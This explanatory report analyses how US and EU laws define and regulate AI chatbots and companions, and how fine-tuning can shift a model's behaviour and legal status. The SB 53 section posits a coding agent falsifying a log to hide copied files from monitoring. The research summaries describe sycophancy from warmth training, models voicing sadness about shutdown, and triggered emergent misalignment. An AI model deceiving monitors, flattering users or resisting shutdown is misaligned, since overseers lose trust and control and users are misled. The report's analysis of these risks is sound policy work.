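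A broad definition is easier to defend when the duties are narrow. S9051B restricts certain things that tutors and coding assistants do, but children can still use them. A tutor can explain fractions without claiming to have feelings. Supporters also have a good reason to cover more than products sold as companions, since Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users leave, which exploits their attachment to keep them online. A child can form that attachment to any product that behaves this way. To support the law, the governor's office used a Common Sense Media survey, cited by Gioino, in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month.

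This defense works well for the bans on secrecy and self-harm, which would hardly affect a good tutor, but less well for the restrictions on memory and opinions, because they also remove useful functions from low-risk products. An exception for health and safety warnings would fix the peanut case without creating much of a loophole for companion apps.

The Business Council also said the law contradicts itself on age. The definition of a "covered minor" requires the operator to have actual knowledge that the user is a child, but the prohibition requires it to check everyone's age before offering the features. The two provisions are compatible if the operator gains that knowledge from the check. The practical complaint that adults have to hand over personal information or use a more limited chatbot is stronger. The law reduces this burden by requiring the operator to offer more than one method,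 at least one of which must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. The operator also has to delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires it to be kept.

### Free speech

Tech:NYC argues that the law's vague language also raises First Amendment concerns. A week after the signing, Brinsa treated a lawsuit as possible. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged S9051B in court.

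Any challenge would have to address whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of the case over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. That ruling didn't settle the question. A company could also argue that it expresses itself through the way it trains a chatbot, or that users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes.

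If the output is protected speech, the list is vulnerable because it restricts speech based on its content. Courts usually apply their strictest test to such laws, and a ban on "personal opinions" looks like one. New York would probably answer that it is regulating the design of a product, as it might regulate a toy, and that a machine's claim to be human is false. That answer is more convincing for a ban on deception than for a ban on opinions or praise.

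Recent cases on social media are mixed. NetChoice, a technology trade association, sued New York on November 13, 2026, over a law requiring platforms to display mental health warnings. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls the warnings "state-scripted". NetChoice argues that the state is forcing companies to express the state's message, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has blocked a similar measure in Colorado. A win for NetChoice would be a greater threat to the notices required of section 1700 operators than to S9051B, which mostly forbids messages and doesn't prescribe any.

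Two other rulings favor the states. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. In *Netchoice stories*, Masnick and Gellis criticize the court for relying on selected horror stories and ignoring evidence that the harm is much less clear. They also connect the ruling to a 2025 Supreme Court decision that allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites. Neither ruling settles whether S9051B would survive a legal challenge. Sixth Circuit rulings don't bind courts in New York, and the Texas case concerned sexual material that states may keep from children anyway, whereas a child may lawfully hear the opinions and compliments covered by S9051B from almost anyone else.

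Because the law has a severability clause, a successful challenge might remove only part of it. If a court struck down the ban on opinions, for example, the ban on encouraging self-harm would stay in force. The provisions against sexual material and the promotion of suicide seem much more likely to survive a challenge than those on opinions and flattery.

### Incident reports in frontier laws

Frontier laws combine a narrow scope test with rules triggered by behavior. They use training compute to choose the models and then require the developer to report certain events. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

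- someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

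A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

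Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a developer uses its new model as a coding agent, and the model edits a log so that the company's monitoring software won't detect that it has copied files. This could be a reportable incident. If researchers had set up the situation to see whether the model would hide its actions, the exception for evaluations would apply. The exception would not cover a test of ordinary coding skill in which the model falsified the log, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception.

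The developer could still argue that a falsified log doesn't demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. This condition keeps trivial cases out of the reports, but it leaves a difficult judgment to the company with the most to lose from an embarrassing report.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and takes effect in January 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). The version that legislators passed in June 2025 listed more behaviors, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the escape of its weights, and the critical failure of its controls. These counted only if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments brought the act much closer to California's wording but kept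 the 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's.

These laws cover only models above a compute threshold, so identical behavior can have different consequences. If a model just above the threshold falsified a log to deceive its developer, both laws could require a report. Neither would require one if Product A's model did the same, because it is below the threshold in both states.

Vague wording causes fewer problems in a reporting law than in a ban. A frontier developer that isn't sure whether an event qualifies can report it with little downside, while a chatbot operator that wrongly judges a compliment to be allowed may owe $25,000. But developers can only report incidents they notice, so one that monitors its internal agents closely will find more to report than one that hardly looks. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify and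 respond to critical safety incidents, and by protecting certain employees who report serious dangers.

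## Definitions by purpose and marketing, and the exclusions

Products A and C run on the same weights, but one company built a general assistant and the other a bot that tracks parcels. A purpose-based definition can distinguish them before either has any users, because it depends on what a company designed or sold the product for.

### How to prove a purpose

Evidence of purpose comes from design documents, advertising and actual use. Design documents, such as product plans and persona prompts, are usually the best evidence, but they are internal, so a regulator may need a subpoena to get them. Advertising is public, but a company can change it quickly. Records of use show what people do with a product, which may differ from what the company intended. But if a company learns that most users of its study aid treat it as a romantic partner, and builds features for those users, it will struggle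 to argue that the product's purpose is studying.

These kinds of evidence can conflict. The business behind product B could call its companion app a "journaling coach" in the app store, while still fine-tuning it on affectionate dialogues and giving the companion a life story in the persona prompt. The new label might let the app avoid regulation under a test based only on marketing, but it shouldn't under one based on design.

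Small words also change what each side has to prove. If a law covers chatbots "designed or marketed" as companions, a regulator needs to prove only design or marketing. An exclusion for chatbots "designed and marketed" for research requires both, and American courts usually require the party claiming an exception to prove that it applies. A chatbot can have side uses and still meet a test that says "primarily", but it can have almost none if the test says "solely" or "only" and a court reads the word literally.

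### Intended purpose in the EU

The EU's AI Act identifies high-risk systems by their "intended purpose". Article 3 defines this as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, and systems intended for them must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

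Suppose product A's instructions tell customers not to use it for hiring, but a recruiter pastes in 200 CVs and asks for a ranking. Hiring is not part of A's intended purpose, so the recruiter's use doesn't by itself make A's developer the provider of a high-risk system. However, a company that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties. If the developer's sales team had promoted A to recruiters as a way to sort applicants, the warning in the instructions would be a poor defense.

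Purpose-based definitions have an obvious weakness because providers write most of the evidence themselves. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but that duty doesn't cover a system left out of the high-risk category because its provider described it too narrowly. Companionship isn't on the high-risk list, so openly selling product B as a companion would not by itself make it high-risk.

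### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act is the main US federal proposal of this kind. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and it has not become law. As introduced, it would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require age checks for users of all AI chatbots.

The introduced text defines a companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "designed to encourage or facilitate" the simulation of interpersonal or emotional interaction, friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication. Advertising would mainly serve as evidence of what a chatbot was designed to do.

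Product B is clearly a companion under this definition, and product C, the garden shop's assistant, is not. Product A is harder to place because of the word "facilitate". Its developer probably didn't set out to encourage friendships, but if it trained the model to respond warmly to people in distress, it arguably designed the model to facilitate emotional interaction. The definition could therefore cover more than products sold as companions. A mistake would have serious consequences, because the developer of a general assistant that counted as a companion would have to turn away everyone under 18.

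### "Primarily simulates human conversation"

Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a definition that doesn't mention companionship. Colorado's governor signed HB 26-1263, the Chatbot Safety Act, on May 29, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the act covers an AI system that is accessible to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive text, images or sound.

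The formula can plausibly be read as describing either a product's form or its purpose. If it describes form, Product A primarily simulates conversation, even when the subject is a spreadsheet, because it does nearly everything by exchanging messages with a user. If it describes purpose, A's operator could say that the assistant primarily drafts letters and fixes code, and that conversation is just how people give it instructions.

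The law's exclusions support the first reading. Colorado's legislators exempted productivity tools for businesses, which would hardly have been necessary if "primarily simulates" already excluded chatbots with a practical purpose. The argument isn't conclusive, because legislators often add exclusions out of caution.

On the second reading, someone would also have to decide how to measure what a product primarily does. Suppose that 3% of A's conversations are purely for companionship and average 40 messages, while the rest average four. Companionship then accounts for 3% of conversations but about 24% of messages. Neither figure is a majority, but for some users companionship would be nearly all they use the assistant for.

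### The exclusions

A law with such a broad definition depends heavily on its exclusions. Tobey and colleagues found exceptions for business uses or other narrow functions in 11 of the 12 state companion laws they compared, all but Hawaii's. The table compares three laws. The Colorado entries follow the House's April text and a Senate committee's amendment of May 5, but legislators changed the bill further on the Senate floor before passing it.

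| Kind of chatbot | California SB 243 | New York section 1700 | Colorado HB 26-1263 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Used only for customer service | Used by a business solely for customer service, or strictly to give related information | Primarily designed for shopping, ordering, customer support and similar help |
| Work and research | Used only for business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance | Primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance | Primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by businesses |
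| Video games | Limited to the game, and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct | No exclusion | Limited to dialogue about the game |
| Voice devices | Stand-alone speakers that don't sustain a relationship and aren't likely to elicit emotional responses | No exclusion | Voice or text assistants for a device, with limits on sexual content and talk of suicide |
| Features of another service | No exclusion | No exclusion | Exempt unless companion-like or part of social media |

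Product A has its strongest case under New York's exclusion for work tools, which depends on design and marketing. Its operator advertises it as a help with work and study, which is close to the exclusion's terms, efficiency and research. Advertising A as someone to talk to at night would undermine this defense. California's exclusion depends on use, and the operator can't say that people use A "only" for productivity, because some use it to talk about their divorces. Colorado's exclusion is for tools aimed at businesses, so it doesn't cover A, which is a consumer app.

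The video game exclusions show how a safety condition can discourage a safe response. In California, a game character stays exempt only if it "cannot" discuss self-harm. Suppose a player tells an innkeeper in a fantasy game that she wants to die. If the innkeeper drops out of character and gives her a crisis line, it has arguably discussed self-harm. The developer could avoid the problem by having the innkeeper ignore her. A court would probably not penalize the developer for providing the crisis line, but the text would be better if it explicitly allowed this.

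Colorado's legislators fixed part of this problem for voice assistants. The April text from the Colorado General Assembly exempted a voice assistant only if it could not "maintain" dialogue related to suicide or self-harm. The Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* replaced "maintain" with "encourage", so an assistant that responds helpfully to a suicidal user has a better claim to stay exempt. The exclusion could also matter for general assistants, because it covers text as well as voice and a phone is a consumer electronic device. A phone maker that built product A into its phones might claim the exclusion, but it would have to show that A cannot generate sexually explicit material.

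For most small businesses, the relevant exclusion is the one for narrow tools. FPF's *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), a letter from the Future of Privacy Forum to Colorado's attorney general, compares state versions of it. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska exempt services designed to provide outputs on a "narrow and discrete purpose". Colorado's exemption uses "topic" instead of "purpose" and adds limits on sexual content and on dialogue about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Connecticut exempts narrow tools unless their primary function involves discussing mental health.

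The Forum considers a bot that tracks orders easy to exempt, and a general-purpose chatbot or an open-ended wellness assistant unlikely to qualify. Tutoring tools and workplace assistants are harder to classify, because they may start with one task but adapt to a user, remember earlier sessions and move into other subjects. The operator of product B could also argue that keeping people company is one narrow purpose. A court would presumably reject this argument, since it would exempt the products that prompted the laws.

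### A hotel bot that makes friendly conversation

Suppose a hotel's website has a chatbot called Marie that handles 10,000 conversations a month. In 9,700 of them, guests ask about rooms, breakfast or parking. In the other 300, guests talk about personal matters. One of these guests, alone at Christmas, spends two hours telling Marie about his family.

New York excludes a system "used by a business entity solely for customer service", so the outcome there depends largely on whose use counts. The hotel can argue that it uses Marie only for customer service, whatever the lonely guest was doing, and that some small talk is part of running a hotel. California's phrase, "used only for customer service", doesn't identify the user, so the two-hour conversation is a bigger threat to the exclusion there. The hotel has little to worry about in Colorado, because Marie is "primarily designed" to help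 with bookings and 97% of the conversations match that design.

If Marie lost the exclusion, a regulator in California or New York would still have to show that it met the definition of a companion, which would be difficult if Marie remembers nothing about guests and rarely asks how they feel. Colorado's definition requires no relationship, so Marie would probably be covered there. New York's S9051B is stricter still because it exempts a customer service bot only if the bot is unable to respond off topic, and 300 personal conversations a month are good evidence that Marie can.

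The hotel could weaken its position by giving Marie a memory and telling it to ask after returning guests' children. That instruction would be a design document showing that the hotel wanted guests to form an attachment as well as make a booking. The hotel would probably still qualify for Colorado's exclusion for commerce, which has no condition about companionship, but it would find it much harder to argue in New York that Marie is "solely for customer service".

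Product C is in a similar position to Marie before that change. The tests treat the three products as follows:

| Test | Product A (general assistant) | Product B (companion app) | Product C (shop bot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk by intended purpose | No, unless its provider promotes it for a listed use | No | No |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Disputable, because of "facilitate" | A companion | Not a companion |
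| California SB 243, exclusions | Probably none applies | None applies | Exempt if customers use it only for service |
| New York section 1700, exclusions | Arguably exempt as a work tool | None applies | Exempt |
| Colorado, definition and exclusions | Probably covered | Covered | Exempt |

### Who wrote the exclusions?

The most disputed exclusion is for chatbots inside another service. As introduced in February, the Colorado General Assembly's HB 26-1263, *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service*, had a broad version that exempted any feature within another application that was not itself a conversational AI service. If product A's developer had put the assistant in a side panel of an email program, the panel could have been exempt while A's own app was covered, even if a teenager had the same conversation in both.

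In March, Transformer reported that this exclusion appeared in five of six similar state bills, all but Georgia's. The six bills closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but added limits on companies' liability. Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, told Transformer that lobbyists were supplying full bill text and using other groups to create an appearance of local support. Google and the bills' sponsors did not respond to Transformer's questions.

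In September, NPR reported that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country. Koustubh Bagchi answered for the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI. Bagchi had not seen any model bill and said Google was working with lawmakers on individual provisions while being "consistent on what they want to see".

The similar wording and Google's public support are good evidence that the company influenced the bills, but Transformer's findings don't establish who wrote each exclusion. Groups on the other side of the debate also commonly supply text for bills. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), which the two groups filed with the children's advocates Fairplay, mentions a model chatbot bill they had developed. Seven states had considered it by July, and members of Congress had recently introduced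 it.

It is easier to judge what an exclusion does than who wrote it. A broad exemption for embedded chatbots favors companies that already own popular email, search or social media services over companies that offer a separate chatbot app. That difference has no obvious connection to the risk for a child.

Colorado's legislators seem to have had similar doubts. By late April the House text no longer had the exclusion, although the full list of exclusions had grown from six to eleven and included theme park attractions. In May the Senate committee restored it, but only for features that are not part of a social media platform and are not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. A chatbot inside a social network would therefore not be exempt, but an assistant inside an email program might be.

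The committee's wording exempts a feature within another program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service", but it is unclear whether this phrase describes the feature or the program. If it describes the feature, the exclusion only exempts things the law already didn't cover. If it describes the program, the exclusion has an effect, but the next few words make little sense, because they would require that the program not be a feature of a social media platform.

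### Colorado's rulemaking

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, decided to write rules for the chatbot law although the law doesn't require them. The Future of Privacy Forum calls his department the first American regulator to issue rules of this kind, and Tobey and colleagues expect the final rules to influence how courts and regulators read similar laws elsewhere.

In July, before the department had drafted anything, NetChoice (2026) asked it to state that general-purpose productivity tools, customer service bots and coding assistants do not count as a service that "primarily simulates human conversation". The trade group argued that the law's core concern is companion-style services marketed to consumers. That may be what worried legislators, but the enacted definition doesn't mention companions or marketing, so the requested rule would have narrowed the law considerably.

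The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out on August 11 and did not define "primarily simulates". Under the draft, a chatbot behind a paywall or a sign-up page counts as "accessible to the general public", but one that a company restricts to its own workforce does not.

The draft also lists what the department would consider when a company claims an exclusion:

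- For business tools, it would look at whether any consumer can use the interface, whether the company markets the tool mainly to businesses, and whether specific business functions determine the design.
- For narrow topics, it would look for a bounded task, such as checking a purchase, answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment.
- For video games, the dialogue would have to relate to the game, and the chatbot could not be the game's primary or only component. This would stop product B from escaping the law as a "dating game".
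- For emotional companionship, it would consider names, avatars and backstories, memory of past conversations, and whether the company promoted or "failed to address" sycophancy in training.

The first of these would count against Product A, since anyone can sign up for it. A version sold only to companies could qualify, even if it used the same model. The draft's examples of narrow topics are all easy cases, so they don't help with the tutoring tools and workplace assistants that the Future of Privacy Forum had raised.

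The last set of factors makes "designed to" depend less on intent. A company could fail the test because it neglected sycophancy, even if it never intended to build a companion. The department would judge whether a service encourages emotional dependence partly by whether its safeguards still worked after a model update, so an embedded assistant could lose its exemption without any change of purpose. This makes relabeling less useful, but it also removes some of the certainty that a purpose-based test is supposed to provide.

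The department circulated a revised draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) credits the draft with several constructive changes but objects that it keeps the January 1 start date. The department's cover letter promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw points out that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general later, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of any obligations.

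The department held its public hearing on October 26, and written comments were due the same day. At the hearing, business groups pressed for changes to both the chatbot rules and the rules on automated decisions, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and its partners asked for stronger rules. As of early December, the department does not appear to have adopted a final version.

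The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page says that the law on automated decisions requires some rules before January 1, but the chatbot law sets no such deadline. The chatbot law takes effect that day even if its rules aren't in place. Unless the final rules adopt NetChoice's reading, the operator of a general assistant would take a considerable risk by assuming that its product doesn't "primarily" simulate conversation.

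## How fine-tuning changes a system's behavior and legal status

A chatbot's status under any of these definitions can change after launch because companies keep training their models. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the data and computation used in the original training, yet it can change how a model talks to people on almost any subject.

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts together with the answers it wants. For each example, the training program calculates the probability the model assigns to each token of the desired answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise those probabilities. The model uses the same weights for every subject, so training it on warm answers about cooking can also make its answers about tax returns warmer.

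A developer can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. A common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does this by training small add-ons for some of the model's matrices, or grids of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 add-on consists of two narrow matrices with a total of 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

### Training models to be warm

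In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested what happens when a developer trains a model to be friendly. They took real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the result, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. The dataset was small, with 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). They tested the warm models after two passes through this data.

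The models became warmer, as intended, but they also made more mistakes. The researchers asked them about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions did worse on all four tasks, and the gap depended on what else was in the user's message:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
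|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than some of these averages.

Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for one drop in the smallest model, so a regulator who checked only general capabilities would have noticed little. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, which suggests that the warmth, rather than fine-tuning alone, caused the mistakes.

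This experiment is directly relevant to companion apps because users often confide in them when sad. But it didn't measure memory, unprompted questions about feelings or ongoing personal dialogue, so it doesn't show whether a warm model would meet New York's definition of a companion.

### Relationship-seeking as a side effect

Training a model only to give answers people like can also make it more like a companion. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with 2023 ratings of chatbot replies by 1,500 people in 75 countries, and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to favor the kinds of reply people had rated highly. One version learned from everybody's ratings together, while another also adapted to each person. Two years after giving their ratings, 530 of the same people talked to both trained versions, the original model, and a version with a personalized prompt,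 without knowing which was which.

An AI grader then scored the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned versions scored 0.63 points higher than the others on relationship-seeking, which includes acting as a social peer, claiming shared experiences and fostering emotional connection. They scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy. People chose an opening reply from one of the two fine-tuned versions about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Conversations with more sycophancy and relationship-seeking got higher ratings even after the researchers accounted for length, although specific, concrete answers mattered more.

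These shifts are modest, and the study can't show what happens over months of use because its conversations lasted only about five turns. But a company that keeps training its assistant on users' ratings could push it a little further in this direction with every update, without anyone deciding to build a companion.

Developers can also deliberately adjust how relationship-seeking a model is. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trained steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. By varying the vector's strength in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers made five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. A company that chose a high setting for such a vector would struggle to argue that it hadn't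 designed the resulting behavior.

Training a model to claim an inner life has side effects. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on text claiming consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown and a desire for lasting memory, neither of which appeared in the training text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. A chatbot that told a child in New York it was sad about being switched off would probably break the state's ban on claiming human emotions.

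Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded five small models for expressing feelings and intentions, using 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?" They compared these models with others they had trained to do the opposite. The human-like models did worse on a test of truthfulness but resisted sycophancy better. Sounding human and being agreeable are therefore different traits, and a company that trains a model for one won't necessarily get the other.

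### Broad effects of narrow training

Some of the best-known experiments show that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in unintended ways, but they provide little evidence about companionship. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, a result called emergent misalignment. If the training examples contained insecure code only after a certain trigger, the model misbehaved only when the trigger was present. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but variable across test questions.

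Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, looked for side effects more systematically. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured 24 traits before and after. They also tried prompts and reinforcement learning. Across all methods, untargeted traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests.

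Even training data that the researchers designed to teach no particular trait caused some drift. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, many kinds of fine-tuning made the model more likely to claim sentience but less caring toward the user. The sentience claims would make it more like a companion, but the reduced caring would have the opposite effect. Fine-tuning may partly undo the earlier training that gave the assistant its character, since the model tended to move back toward its state before that training.

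Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. They found the side effects of fine-tuning hard to predict. The best predictor was how the same data had affected other models, and Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts were considerably worse. The researchers recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, which seems sensible even for a business that has trained on harmless data.

Some fine-tuning causes little drift, however. *Objective Matters* (2026) compares several ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. With small and medium amounts of training, narcissism and related traits changed only modestly, and most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning increased these traits the most, which fits earlier findings that long training on one task can change a model's behavior more broadly. Two other methods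 produced almost no measurable drift at any amount of training. One of them penalizes the model for moving too far from its original outputs, so developers have some means of improving a model's mathematics without changing its personality.

### Measuring a shift with persona vectors

Developers can look for these shifts inside a model as well as in its answers. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for this in 2025, which they called persona vectors. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, its activations. A developer collects responses that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and responses that don't, then compares the average activations:

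persona vector v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

shift = (average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before) · v / |v|

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and |v| is the length of the vector. Activations in real models have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two and v were (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If fine-tuning moved the average activation by (1, 2), the shift toward the trait would be (1 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5, or 2.2.

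The same calculation can warn of changes in behavior before training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight persona vectors to models fine-tuned on false answers. Dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism increased the most, and more so when the data was more wrong. When the researchers ran the training data through the original model, the same three traits already stood out.

A company could presumably build a vector for relationship-seeking and check its training data in this way. If the check showed a strong shift toward relationship-seeking and the company trained on the data anyway, it would have trouble arguing in court that the change was an accident.

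*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a related monitor, which Nghiem and colleagues built on four kinds of fine-tuning data and tested on three others. The monitor distinguished harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly. But it detected significant drift at about the same point in training as tests of the model's answers did, so it gave little advance warning. All such methods require access to the model's internals. The business behind product B has that access because it downloaded the weights. The garden shop, which rents product A's model, does not, and neither does a regulator unless the developer cooperates.

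### The EU's one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and keep a copyright policy. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the modifier as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

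Suppose the 20 million tokens in product B's fine-tuning were 10 million tokens of affectionate dialogue that the business used twice. The usual formula gives the compute for one pass:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold is a third of the original 7.2 × 10²³, or 2.4 × 10²³. That is 500,000 times the compute the business used in one pass and 250,000 times what it used in both. The business would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The warmth experiment used even less data than product B. Its training examples had at most 1,024 tokens each, so two passes through 3,667 replies come to no more than about 7.5 million tokens.

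If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission (2025) uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For product B's model, that would be a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². One pass of the fine-tuning would still use about 70,000 times less compute than that. For a model with systemic risk, such as product A's, the figure is a third of 10²⁵.

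The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. It expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present, and its *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning won't create new duties for the developers who do it. A modifier that does become a provider normally has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier also has to notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the modified model's risks.

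The one-third compute threshold is a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Making a model friendlier probably doesn't, so the business behind product B would likely not have these duties even if the Commission ignored compute. That seems reasonable, because a copyright policy would not help a lonely user.

The rule is harder to defend on safety grounds. Hunter and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that a few malicious training examples can undermine a model's safeguards, so someone could make a systemic-risk model considerably more dangerous with very little compute. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say. But someone relying on the published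 figure would have little reason to expect to be treated as a provider.

### Article 25 and changed purposes

The Act treats high-risk systems differently. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes amendments from 2026, gives three ways for another company to become the provider of a high-risk system:

- putting its own name or trademark on one that is already on the market
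- substantially modifying one, if it remains high-risk
- changing the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

None of these depends on compute. If a recruitment firm took product A and offered it to employers as a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm would become the provider even if it had trained nothing. Product A's developer would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would still have to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and give the firm access for testing. The developer could avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, so the developer of a general assistant has a good reason to put that in its terms.

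It can be hard to show that such an assistant's purpose has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems is already more difficult to discern. Article 25 also doesn't cover product B, because companionship isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

### When an assistant's developer ships a warmer update

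Suppose product A's developer fine-tunes its model on 100 million tokens of friendlier conversations. This takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.0005% of the original total. Under the EU guidelines, a provider's own later training produces a new stage of the same model, so the developer has to keep its documentation and systemic risk assessment up to date. The model's legal status doesn't change. The table shows the different results under the chatbot laws, and what happens when a third party turns an open model into product B.

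| Test | Warmer update to product A | Third party tunes an open model into product B | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (EU one-third rule) | Same model and provider | Tuner isn't a provider | No |
| Capability (California SB 243) | No change, since A was probably covered already | Covered, and would probably have been without the tuning | No |
| Behavior (New York section 1700) | Could become a companion | Covered if the app has a memory | Yes, on one reading of "designed to" |
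| Purpose (GUARD Act, as introduced) | Depends on why the developer made the change | A companion | Yes |
| Conduct rule (New York S9051B) | Covered already, but may break the ban more often | Covered, and likely to break the ban | Not expressly |

The New York definition is the most sensitive to an update. If an update raised the share of A's conversations with unprompted questions about feelings from the 0.2% supposed earlier to 2%, a million conversations a day would include them, and the operator could no longer easily dismiss them as occasional lapses.

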